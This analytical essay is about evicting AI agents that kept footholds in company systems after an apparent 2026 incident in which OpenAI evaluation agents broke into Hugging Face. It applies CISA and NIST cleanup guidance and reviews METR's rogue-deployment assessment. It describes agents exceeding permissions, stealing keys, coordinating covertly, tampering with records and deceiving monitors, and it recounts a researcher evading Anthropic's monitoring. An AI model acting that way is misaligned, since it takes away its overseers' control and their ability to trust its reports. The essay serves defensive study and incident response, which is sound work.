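Crosby and Wallach stress that a tamper-evident log must have auditors, because tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. Anything else the log records also goes unnoticed unless someone reads it, and reading agents' logs is expensive. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR's team used about $400,000 of model time in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, and reading 20,000 transcripts at that rate would cost about $6 million. A routine monitor could be much cheaper, since METR was reconstructing a complicated story and ran many of its searches more than once. But people can't read this much text themselves, so they depend on automated monitors to choose what they see.

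OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and set deadlines for responding to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't show that the alarm is false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI describes these deadlines as applying to its reasoning monitors, whereas the first alert of 19 July came from a cybersecurity tool. Had the deadlines applied to that alert, they would have meant a pause within an hour, well before the time by which agents had read the 956 secrets.

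OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the team would still have had to act on the page. The 27 June alert reached responders, who used intact records to work out what had happened but still let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run unless they could show the alarm was false, and their own investigation had just confirmed it was real.

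## How can responders remove every foothold and show that it is gone?

Pausing a run stops its agents but leaves their footholds in place. Removing those footholds takes several steps, and the order matters. For example, if responders send a new password to a machine that the intruder still controls, the intruder gets it too.

In 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, an unusually detailed procedure for government networks that the SolarWinds intruders had entered. The agency tells responders to complete every step in the order given. Many organisations have struggled for years with "the correct sequencing of actions", according to CISA's Jermaine Roebuck, quoted by MeriTalk. CISA now offers a free tool that builds an eviction plan from the attack techniques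 responders have seen. According to CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool User Guide*, the tool looks up countermeasures for each technique in MITRE's catalogue and adds a few general ones. It can't suggest a specific countermeasure for a technique that nobody noticed.

An AI developer could adapt the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Establish which systems the intruder could have reached.
2. Cut off those systems' communication.
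3. Preserve evidence.
4. Stop the agents, and anything that would restart them.
5. Replace keys and passwords.
6. Rebuild from a known-good source.
7. Verify the result.
8. Reconnect.

To establish the scope, CISA's responders treat every credential found on a compromised machine as stolen, and every system that the corresponding accounts then accessed as compromised. The scope can grow quickly. If one machine holds three credentials and each was used to access a different 20 machines, 60 more are in scope, and each of those may hold credentials of its own. A credential that many jobs share, like the one for OpenAI's Artifactory, can bring most of a cluster into scope at once. Including too many systems causes unnecessary downtime, but missing one compromised system can waste the whole effort.

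### Act at once or map the intrusion first?

Responders who act before they know the full scope may warn the intruder. This happened to Barracuda Networks, which sells email-filtering appliances. In May 2023 it discovered that a hacking group had been breaking into them since the previous October. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) reports that after Barracuda began releasing fixes, the group altered its malware within a day or two and added new ways to keep its access. From 22 to 24 May it moved quickly against victims in at least 16 countries.

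A second, more intense surge followed in early June, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack*. The fixes seem to have closed the original vulnerability, since investigators found no newly compromised appliances. But the group kept access to a few important targets through footholds it had installed before or soon after the fixes.

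In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the standards agency NIST tells responders to weigh quick recovery against the value of watching the attacker. It warns that a deliberate delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems.

The better choice depends on the intruder's speed. Suppose an intruder has ten footholds. Responders who act immediately would find each with a probability of 80%, and a day of mapping would raise this to 95%. A human intruder who adds one foothold during that day has 11:

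act at once: 0.80^10 ≈ 11%
map for a day: 0.95^11 ≈ 57%

Mapping is clearly better here. But if a group of agents adds ten footholds an hour, it has 250 by the end of the day, and the chance of finding them all is close to zero. Acting at once gives only an 11% chance, so responders would have to rebuild most of what they might otherwise have searched.

OpenAI's agents moved fast enough for this to matter. OpenAI found that they went from running code in one container at Hugging Face to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

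An AI developer can largely avoid the dilemma by freezing the affected area before mapping it. A warning is of little use to an agent that can no longer run or send anything. The developer owns the machines, the orchestrator and the model service, so it can stop all three at once, whereas Barracuda's appliances were in its customers' offices. The developer can later run the same model in a sealed copy of the environment and see what it tries, which may reveal some of what watching would have shown.

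The freeze has to be quick and reach everything the agents use. NIST suggests letting security tools take some containment actions automatically, such as halting an infected container, and deciding in advance who may disconnect or shut down systems. With agents this fast, the first containment step probably has to be automatic. The main drawback is false alarms. If an accelerator-hour costs $3, a false alarm that freezes 10,000 accelerators for two hours wastes $60,000, which a large developer could afford several times a year but not several times a day.

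### Cutting off communication, saving evidence and stopping the agents

CISA expects that evicting an intruder will require disconnecting the whole network from the internet for three to five days. It allows responders to disconnect less of the network if they can definitively identify every compromised system, but warns that an intruder using stolen credentials will often look like an ordinary user. An AI developer also has to cut internal connections, because agents can leave material for one another in a registry or shared folder without using the internet. On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access from workloads in its research sandboxes. It also deleted the private links between the sandboxes and a service that fetched web pages.

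Once responders have cut off communication, they can save evidence before they stop anything. Stopping a process destroys what it held in memory, which may include stolen keys or the address of another foothold. Copying 2 TB of memory at 2 GB per second takes about 17 minutes, which is a long time if the agent is still connected but acceptable if it isn't. If responders can't isolate a machine, they should usually stop it at once and accept losing the evidence. The saved copies also contain the footholds, so responders need to store them where no automatic recovery process will use them.

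Responders stop the agents by suspending the schedules and job descriptions that could restart them, blocking new launches of the same evaluation, and then ending the processes. They must also decide whether to stop one run or every instance of the model. Stopping every instance interrupts useful work, but leaving some running makes sense only if those instances can't reach anything the stopped agents wrote.

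AI can help responders analyse the evidence faster. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and reported finishing in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. An AI developer has capable models of its own, but one of them may be the intruder. If the developer keeps a vetted model from another developer ready to run offline, it can avoid using a model to investigate other instances of itself.

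### When to replace keys

Responders have good reasons to replace keys both before and after a rebuild. An intruder can use old keys to return during the work, but new keys may leak if responders deliver them to machines they haven't cleaned.

CISA tells agencies to reset the central key behind their Windows logins straight after disconnecting, and to change most other passwords only after rebuilding the compromised machines. They reset the key twice because Windows also accepts the previous one. An AI developer can do much the same by revoking old credentials as soon as the agents have stopped and issuing new ones only to machines it has rebuilt. Nothing that needs a credential will work in between, so the developer has to rebuild the identity service first. NIST advises organisations to have a tested procedure for redeploying it in an emergency.

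### How far back to rebuild

Responders have to choose a rebuild point for each store, meaning the date of the copy they restore it from. This date has to be before the intruder could first write to the store, because a later copy might contain a foothold. Going back further than necessary discards more work.

Suppose a company discovers a breach today and traces the first known write to 77 days ago, when an agent put a file in the artifact registry. (At OpenAI the gap between the first known file and the first security incident was 76 days.) The company keeps daily backups for 30 days, so its oldest backup dates from 47 days after that write. No backup of the registry is known to be good. Other stores may be in a better position, because the intruder may have reached them later:

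| Store | Intruder's first known chance to write | Best source for a rebuild | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact registry | 77 days ago | New builds from reviewed source code | Time, and any packages it can't rebuild |
| Source repository | 77 days ago | The version from 78 days ago, in the repository's own history | Later changes, until people review them again |
| Identity service | 12 days ago | A backup from 14 days ago, with new keys | Two weeks of account changes |
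| Training run that began 40 days ago | From its first day | None | Up to 40 days of training |

At 5,000 changes a day, responders have 385,000 changes to reconsider. If 2% affect permissions, builds, tests or dependencies and need careful human review, that is 7,700 changes. At 15 minutes each, they would take 1,925 hours to review, or about three working weeks for 25 reviewers who can each concentrate for five hours a day. The company could restore those 7,700 as people approve them and accept some risk by leaving the rest to automated reviewers.

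The training run is the hardest thing to discard, because 40 days on 10,000 accelerators uses 9.6 million accelerator-hours, or $28.8 million at $3 an hour. The company will want to keep the weights, which may be reasonable if it can show that the agent never had write access to the training data, the training code or the checkpoints. Showing this will be difficult if the run installed software from the compromised registry.

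The intruder may also have made changes before the first known write. Suppose responders think there is a 60% chance that the known write was the first, a 25% chance that the intruder had access up to two weeks earlier, a 10% chance that access began two to six weeks earlier, and a 5% chance that it began before that. Rebuilding from just before the known write then has a 60% chance of avoiding the intruder. Going back two more weeks raises this to 85%, and another four weeks to 95%. The extra two weeks look worthwhile for an identity service, but perhaps not for a shared folder of research notes. These estimates need to account for how long the company keeps its logs. If the logs cover only 90 days, responders won't find a write from 100 days ago.

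The company could have avoided much of this at little cost by also keeping one backup a month for a year. It would store 42 copies instead of 30, and one of them would date from at most about a month before the rebuild point it needed. The backups need separate administrators because intruders may target them. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes intruders targeting recovery mechanisms in 2025. NIST recommends checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them, but these checks can miss things.

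### Beneath the operating system

Reinstalling the operating system replaces what is on a machine's disk but usually not its firmware, the software stored on chips that starts the machine before the operating system loads. Network cards, disks and accelerators have firmware too. Most servers also contain a management controller, a separate computer that lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely, even when its main processors are off. An intruder in any of these places could survive a reinstallation, and one in the management controller might be able to interfere with it.

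The Barracuda case shows what responders do when they don't trust a reinstallation. On 6 June 2023, less than three weeks after the first fix, the company told affected customers to replace their appliances regardless of which fixes they had installed. Rapid7's *CVE-2023-2868* (2023) reports that this applied to physical appliances. Two days later, according to TechTarget's *Barracuda Replace vulnerable ESG devices immediately*, the company still hadn't explained how to replace them. Rapid7, as quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *Barracuda Urges Replacement of ESG Devices*, inferred that the intruder was embedded so deeply that "even wiping the device wouldn't eradicate attacker access".

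The published evidence doesn't establish that. The footholds that Larsen and colleagues described in mid-June were scheduled tasks, start-up files and altered programs. Wiping the appliance and reinstalling its software from a clean source should remove all of these. Replacement was probably still good advice, because customers couldn't easily inspect a closed appliance and the intruders had already adapted to two rounds of fixes. Larsen and colleagues also told customers to replace every credential and certificate that had been on an appliance, and to search the rest of their networks, because the intruders had sometimes moved from the appliance to other systems. A customer who copied the old appliance's settings to the new one would also have had to check them.

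NIST says hardware may need to be replaced when a highly sophisticated intruder's methods are not fully known. An AI developer could replace ten suspect servers but could hardly replace a whole cluster, so it needs a way to check the firmware on the servers it keeps. NIST's separate firmware guidelines, SP 800-193 (2018), set three goals: protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and restore a good copy.

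Measured start-up helps with detection. Each program that runs as the machine starts computes a hash of the next one before handing over control, and sends that hash to a security chip. The chip combines it with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value, latest measurement)

As in a hash chain, later programs can add to the value but can't change it back. A remote server then sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs this number together with its final value. This signed, hardware-backed evidence of what the machine has started is called attestation. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer. If the value doesn't match the approved firmware and system image, the identity service can refuse the machine credentials.

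Attestation depends on the program that takes the first measurement, because an altered one could report the hash of the original. Manufacturers therefore put that program where software can't change it. Attestation still covers only what the machine started, so it won't reveal an intruder who entered an hour later through a flaw in approved software. It may also leave out the firmware in network cards or disks. Every legitimate update changes the expected value, and a company that falls behind on recording new values will get so many mismatches that staff may start to ignore them.

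OpenAI's report doesn't mention firmware. The host that agents fully controlled on 19 July belonged to a managed cloud service, where the provider normally looks after the hardware. A developer that rents machines this way has to ask the provider what it checks before giving a machine to someone else or back to the developer.

### Verifying the result

After a search or a rebuild, companies often announce that they have found no evidence of remaining access. This means very little unless they also explain how likely they were to detect any access that remained.

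Suppose there is a 40% chance that a foothold remains after a cleanup, and responders search again and find nothing. If their search would detect a remaining foothold 95% of the time, the chance that one remains falls to about 3%. If it would detect one only half the time, the chance falls to 25%. If the intruder has erased the records that the search relies on, the chance stays at 40%. Responders could truthfully report "no evidence of remaining access" in all three cases.

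To show that a foothold is gone, responders need checks that would fail if it were still there. They can present the old key to every service and confirm that each refuses it. They can also compare the complete list of accounts with staff records, or confirm that every machine attests to the approved image. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, but described its container images and published packages as "verified clean". A claim that files are "verified clean" is stronger if staff have compared every file with its expected digest, because an altered file would fail the comparison.

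Even these checks cover only the stores that responders thought to include. CISA (2021) says its guidance reduces the likelihood that an intruder keeps a foothold, and it tells agencies to report their remaining risk to senior leaders. It also recommends confirming that staff have completed each task on every system, and disconnecting any machine they haven't finished. People who didn't do the cleanup should do the checking, since someone who overlooked a service during the rebuild may well overlook it again.

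### Reconnecting

Leaders have to decide when to reconnect, and every day offline costs money. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations the day after its first rebuild, and the agents were back on the internet within another day. After the second cleanup, it let models run again only one workload at a time, under tighter restrictions.

Reconnecting in stages limits the damage if a foothold remains. A developer could start with jobs that people launch themselves, then allow agents with few permissions, and finally restart the type of evaluation that caused the breach. Before that last step, it could run the same evaluation in a sealed copy of the rebuilt environment. This would test for unknown flaws as well as footholds, and might have found the flaw that let OpenAI's agents out again in July.

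CISA tells agencies to watch closely for weeks after reconnecting, because the SolarWinds intruders were extremely patient. Failed logins with passwords that have since been replaced are a useful sign, since only the intruder or a forgotten program should still be using them. A quiet period is harder to interpret when the intruder is an AI agent. A key in a shared cache does nothing until an agent finds it, so a month without incident is weak evidence that the foothold is gone if the company ran no agents that could have looked there.

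### Rebuilding machines routinely

A company can also rebuild machines on a schedule, whether or not it suspects an intruder. Each machine finishes or saves its work, erases its disk and starts again from a signed system image. If this happens every seven days, a foothold on the disk lasts at most seven days, even if nobody discovers it.

Rebuilding machines regularly takes up little capacity. If a rebuild takes 20 minutes, a cluster of 10,000 machines that rebuilds each one weekly has about 20 out of service at any time, or 0.2%. Daily rebuilding would raise this to about 139 machines, or 1.4%. Rebuilding machines used in a long training run means pausing the run and resuming from a checkpoint, so a developer may prefer to rebuild them during interruptions that would happen anyway.

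An intruder that spreads from machine to machine can survive scheduled rebuilds by returning to a rebuilt machine from one that is still waiting. Rebuilt machines therefore should not accept connections from the others until those are rebuilt too, or the company has to rebuild a whole group together. Routine rebuilding also makes the system image a more valuable target, because a backdoor in the image would reach every machine within a week, with a valid signature.

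Scheduled rebuilds clear only the machines' own disks and memory. They don't clear the source repository, the registry, the orchestrator's desired state, shared storage, checkpoints, the identity service or firmware. They also can't remove a key that an agent has copied outside the company. Rebuilding OpenAI's worker machines every week would have left the agents' message boards and the stolen signing key in place, because both were in Artifactory's storage.

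### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August report lists many changes, some complete and others still under way. Few of them remove footholds:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Removing Artifactory from the research environment | Removes the footholds in it, and a place to leave new ones |
| Moving the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage and re-keying them | Makes it harder to run the model again |
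| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code | Makes entry harder, and removes footholds inside a sandbox if staff discard it after each run |
| Two independent layers of network isolation | Makes entry and outside communication harder |
| Regular attacks on its own systems by its own models | Finds flaws before an intruder does |
| Host sensors, tripwires and monitoring of agents' reasoning | Speeds up detection |
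| Tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task | Speeds up stopping |
| Named decision-makers for pausing work and approving its return | Speeds up the response, and may prevent a hasty restart |

Removing Artifactory is the clearest gain, because it eliminated a place where footholds could be stored instead of just cleaning it. OpenAI also plans to isolate, restrict or replace other services that sandboxes can reach. Replacing a service could remove footholds in the same way, while restricting it might leave them in place. Network isolation weakens any foothold that needs an outside connection, but it would not have stopped the second group of agents from finding the stolen key, which was already inside.

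Most of the plan is about preventing and detecting the next breach. This priority is sensible because a breach that OpenAI stops within an hour leaves less to clean up than one that lasts 11 weeks. But the report doesn't mention routine rebuilding, a maximum lifetime for credentials, or how long OpenAI keeps its backups. OpenAI may have unpublished rules on all of these.

OpenAI plans to have its own models look for vulnerabilities and check that security controls work. It could extend these tests to cleanup by having a separate team plant harmless accounts, scheduled jobs and files in a test cluster, then asking responders to clean the cluster as if an intruder had broken in. The share of planted items they found and removed would give OpenAI a measured detection rate to replace the 95% assumed here.

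## Could today's AI systems keep a foothold against a determined shutdown?

An unnoticed intruder can leave a key in a shared folder and wait. Once responders know about the intruder, it can keep its foothold only if something it left survives while they freeze machines, replace credentials and read its records. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI regained access while nobody was looking for them, so the incident doesn't settle whether any current system could outlast a company determined to remove it. The best evidence on that question comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report, which describes the agents of February and March 2026.

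### METR's finding

For the assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then judged whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and make it robust.

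How robust a rogue deployment is depends on how hard the company tries to stop it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, but they couldn't hide one "of significant scale" from an active investigation or make one withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of running agents, which excludes a stolen key in a cache or an unused administrator account. METR could therefore be right about rogue deployments even if small, inactive footholds like these often survive an eviction.

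Part of the evidence is that agents could finish software projects that take people days or weeks, provided they could easily check their progress, but were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. An agent that is hiding can't learn by trial and error, because one failed attempt may expose it.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the full report, an agent trying to survive an investigation would need its transcripts, credentials and cloud records to all fit one innocent explanation, and a single inconsistency could expose it. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. He compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which were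 effective.

The test is rough because it has only 32 items. A model that classified each strategy correctly 60% of the time would still get 17 or fewer right in about a quarter of attempts. But the result still suggests that the models weren't expert at classifying these strategies, and recognising a good plan is usually easier than inventing one.

Rein thought that a rogue Claude could get enough computing power to run about one copy of an existing frontier model, but that Anthropic would catch it within days or at most weeks and could then reverse most of what Claude had done. Copying the weights would have been harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to them.

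This could change quickly if agents became slightly more careful. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each day of making a mistake that exposes it, which roughly fits Rein's estimate. Its chance of lasting 30 days is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the daily chance of exposure were 1%, that chance would be 74%. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The finding also depends on monitors being able to read an agent's reasoning. Rein disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but METR thinks the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also been reading Rein's notes and brainstorming. The models METR studied had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so they would have had difficulty planning such an attack without leaving similar notes.

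An AI agent could start a rogue deployment for a mundane reason, such as running short of computing power during a task. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. In one case described by 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular model through an account that had no credit left, so it found a free model online and used that instead. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

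### Limits of the assessment

METR inferred what would probably happen if agents tried to stay in a system while a company tried to remove them. It based this on agents' related skills, Rein's exercise and what the companies told it, and lists no evidence from an actual contest of this kind. The inference was reasonable in March, when agents were making obvious mistakes, but it gives little idea of how large the companies' advantage was.

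METR also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any company could leave without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Participants could redact or anonymise details, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to the risk. METR acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected its judgment. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and it didn't need the companies' approval to publish the overall report.

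METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026, but had not published a second round by early December.

### An earlier test of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already measured some of the relevant skills. Its 2025 benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families. They cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, starting the copy on new machines, and staying on those machines for long periods. The institute tested five frontier models in a sandbox, with simulated cloud and payment services where possible.

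The models could start copies on rented cloud machines, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. But they struggled to pass the identity checks that companies require of new customers, and to set up agents that would keep running reliably. UK AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, but were improving rapidly.

UK AISI explains that a model that can't do all of the benchmark's component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them might still fail at the whole process. It is also easier for a model to stay on a rented machine for a long time than to stay there while the machine's owner tries to remove it.

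An agent inside an AI developer can skip most of these tasks, because it only needs a small script that calls the company's own model service. It would still need to achieve persistence, which was difficult for the 2025 models.

Those scores are now out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes newer results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* summarises them as showing that self-replication capability is increasing fast. The incident at OpenAI has since provided evidence from real systems, although those agents weren't trying to replicate.

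### What the July incident adds

The incident confirms the first half of METR's finding and goes somewhat beyond it. It provides much less evidence about the second half because OpenAI's two cleanups differed so much.

| Pressure on the agents | METR's finding for early 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight | Agents could plausibly run a small rogue deployment | Agent-made administrator accounts lasted nine days, and other agents used a stolen key six days after its theft |
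| An active investigation | Agents couldn't hide a deployment of significant scale | Responders found accounts and plugins on 5 July, but their leaders didn't realise how important the message board was |
| A high-priority shutdown | Agents couldn't make a deployment withstand it | OpenAI reports no return after 20 July, when it began shutting down the main model |

OpenAI relaunched the same evaluation soon after the first cleanup, so that cleanup was not a determined shutdown in METR's sense. The second cleanup came much closer, although OpenAI reports no sign that the agents resisted removal. It also involved withdrawing the main model, which a company in a commercial race may be reluctant to do every time.

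Even a determined company can miss something, as OpenAI did with the checkpoint it overlooked until 29 July. Nothing suggests an agent hid it, but an agent that knew about it could have gained four more days there without any skill at hiding.

The agents' organisation was sturdier than a single rogue program in that most of the group would probably have carried on without its most prominent coordinator, though removing it would have been disruptive. METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. But the group still depended on OpenAI to keep launching and running its members, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

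### Evidence about newer models

Anthropic's case for the safety of its own models relies heavily on their limited capabilities. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than the company believes. Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm "likely" to be mitigated if the cause is a known flaw in a model's goals, but only "somewhat likely" if the model has a hidden flaw that affects its behaviour everywhere.

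Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

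The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Still, their conclusion fits METR's earlier finding that agents' weaknesses provided much of the protection. A company that relies on those weaknesses has to know when they disappear.

That is becoming more difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more extensive access to Anthropic, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Both publications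 concern AI research rather than footholds, but a model that can run a long research project without supervision has some of the planning ability that the agents of March lacked.

In late November, Axios reported on Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models, citing more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some of those sources described tests in which the systems had become difficult or at times impossible to control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that the most advanced systems reportedly gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors.

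These accounts come from anonymous employees and don't explain what "control" meant in the tests. A model that escapes a sandbox is hard to contain, but stopping its run may be enough to remove it. None of the accounts shows a model keeping access while staff tried to remove it. The reports of deceptive reasoning cast more doubt on METR's finding, because readable reasoning was one of the main obstacles to a rogue agent's plan succeeding. If newer models can mislead the people and monitors reading their reasoning, the March assessment is too optimistic about those models.

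Agents have already regained access under ordinary oversight, but the evidence therefore does not support a firm answer for a determined shutdown. I would be surprised if the models released by mid-2026 could outlast a company willing to freeze everything they used. Nobody has published enough to say whether the strongest unreleased models could.

### How serious a warning was it?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the July incident, suggests in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that it may be "the clearest warning shot we ever get". Cotra compares it with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, in which a single agent typically edited a test or read an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted individual runs, and some tampered with their own records.

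Cotra thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to maintain a covert deployment inside the company. They could weaken the systems meant to detect it, then bring in more capable models as the company develops them. In August 2026, Cotra expected frontier agents to be able to establish such a deployment within about six months.

The incident supports part of this argument. Agents divided up work, passed it to successors and obtained credentials for a monitoring tool's sensors. But they also overloaded the service they depended on, which led responders to find them on 5 July. Cotra acknowledges that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, so the incident is weak evidence of how well they could have hidden. If they had tried to hide, they might have been much harder to find, or they might have made the same mistakes that METR saw in March.

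Sceptics put more weight on how companies ran their tests. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is probably right, since OpenAI gave unrelated agents a shared credential, ran the evaluation without its usual safeguards, and let it continue after the alert of 27 June. But the essay also warns that the problem of controlling more capable agents is still unsolved, and that companies will need better methods as well as the discipline to use existing ones.

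Misconfiguration better explains some other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. By contrast, agents at OpenAI had to break through barriers, and some recognised they were exceeding their task. The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

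Anthropic seems to have overstated the explanation even for its own cases. According to the critic's list that thezvi reprints, it told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim.

Anthropic's investigation also shows that a search can miss incidents even when no one is hiding them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. A fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered only in August, while staff were collecting transcripts for METR. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

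In the Korea Times article, the economist Daron Acemoglu accepts that the models are misbehaving but blames training that rewards them for scoring well on narrow measures. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. This fits what METR found about motive, but it depends on companies making those improvements. Rein got past one company's monitors with modest effort, and a company may not know that its monitoring is inadequate until an agent has defeated it.

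The agents were willing to join experiments that risked their own runs. Some people find this reassuring, since an agent like that has less reason to resist being stopped. But a group whose members readily give up their runs to help one another could be harder to remove than a single agent trying to save itself. The agents' willingness also had limits. According to Cotra, the agent that came up with one series of these experiments backed out of its own turn after estimating the risk of ruining its run at more than 10%.

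### Exercises that would settle the question

A timed eviction exercise would measure robustness much more directly than a benchmark. A red team would plant footholds for defenders to find, as in a test of cleanup alone, but would also place live agents in a sealed copy of the company's cluster and leave them free to respond. Organisers would record how long the cleanup took, what it missed, and whether any agent regained access after the defenders declared the cluster clean.

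Running the exercise with and without active agents would separate the danger from planted access from the danger from the agents themselves. If defenders miss planted keys when no agent is running, the company needs a better inventory or more thorough rebuilding. If they find everything in that version but fail against active agents, their main problem is that they respond too slowly.

A simple ratio shows how speed matters:

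new footholds per existing foothold = new footholds each one produces per hour × hours before removal

Suppose each foothold lets an agent create another every six hours. If defenders remove each one after four hours on average, it produces about 0.67 new footholds before it is removed, and the footholds tend to die out. If removal takes eight hours, each produces about 1.33, and they tend to multiply. Freezing the whole cluster stops the agent from creating more, so the exercise should also measure how long it takes to get permission for a freeze.

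One successful exercise wouldn't prove much. Even if defenders won 20 exercises out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 straight wins. A company could automate many of these exercises in small test clusters and stage a few at full scale with its real response team.

Researchers could test motive separately by giving agents a long task, telling some of them that their access will end before they can finish, and comparing what the two groups leave behind. A model may behave better if it suspects a test, so researchers should also look for attempts to keep access in records of ordinary use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour,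 read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing infrastructure, and investigators with these permissions could check whether it had also rewarded them for keeping access to systems.

Companies would have to run these exercises on their strongest internal models before giving those models broad access to real infrastructure. Results from the models they sell could be months out of date for the models already in use inside the company.
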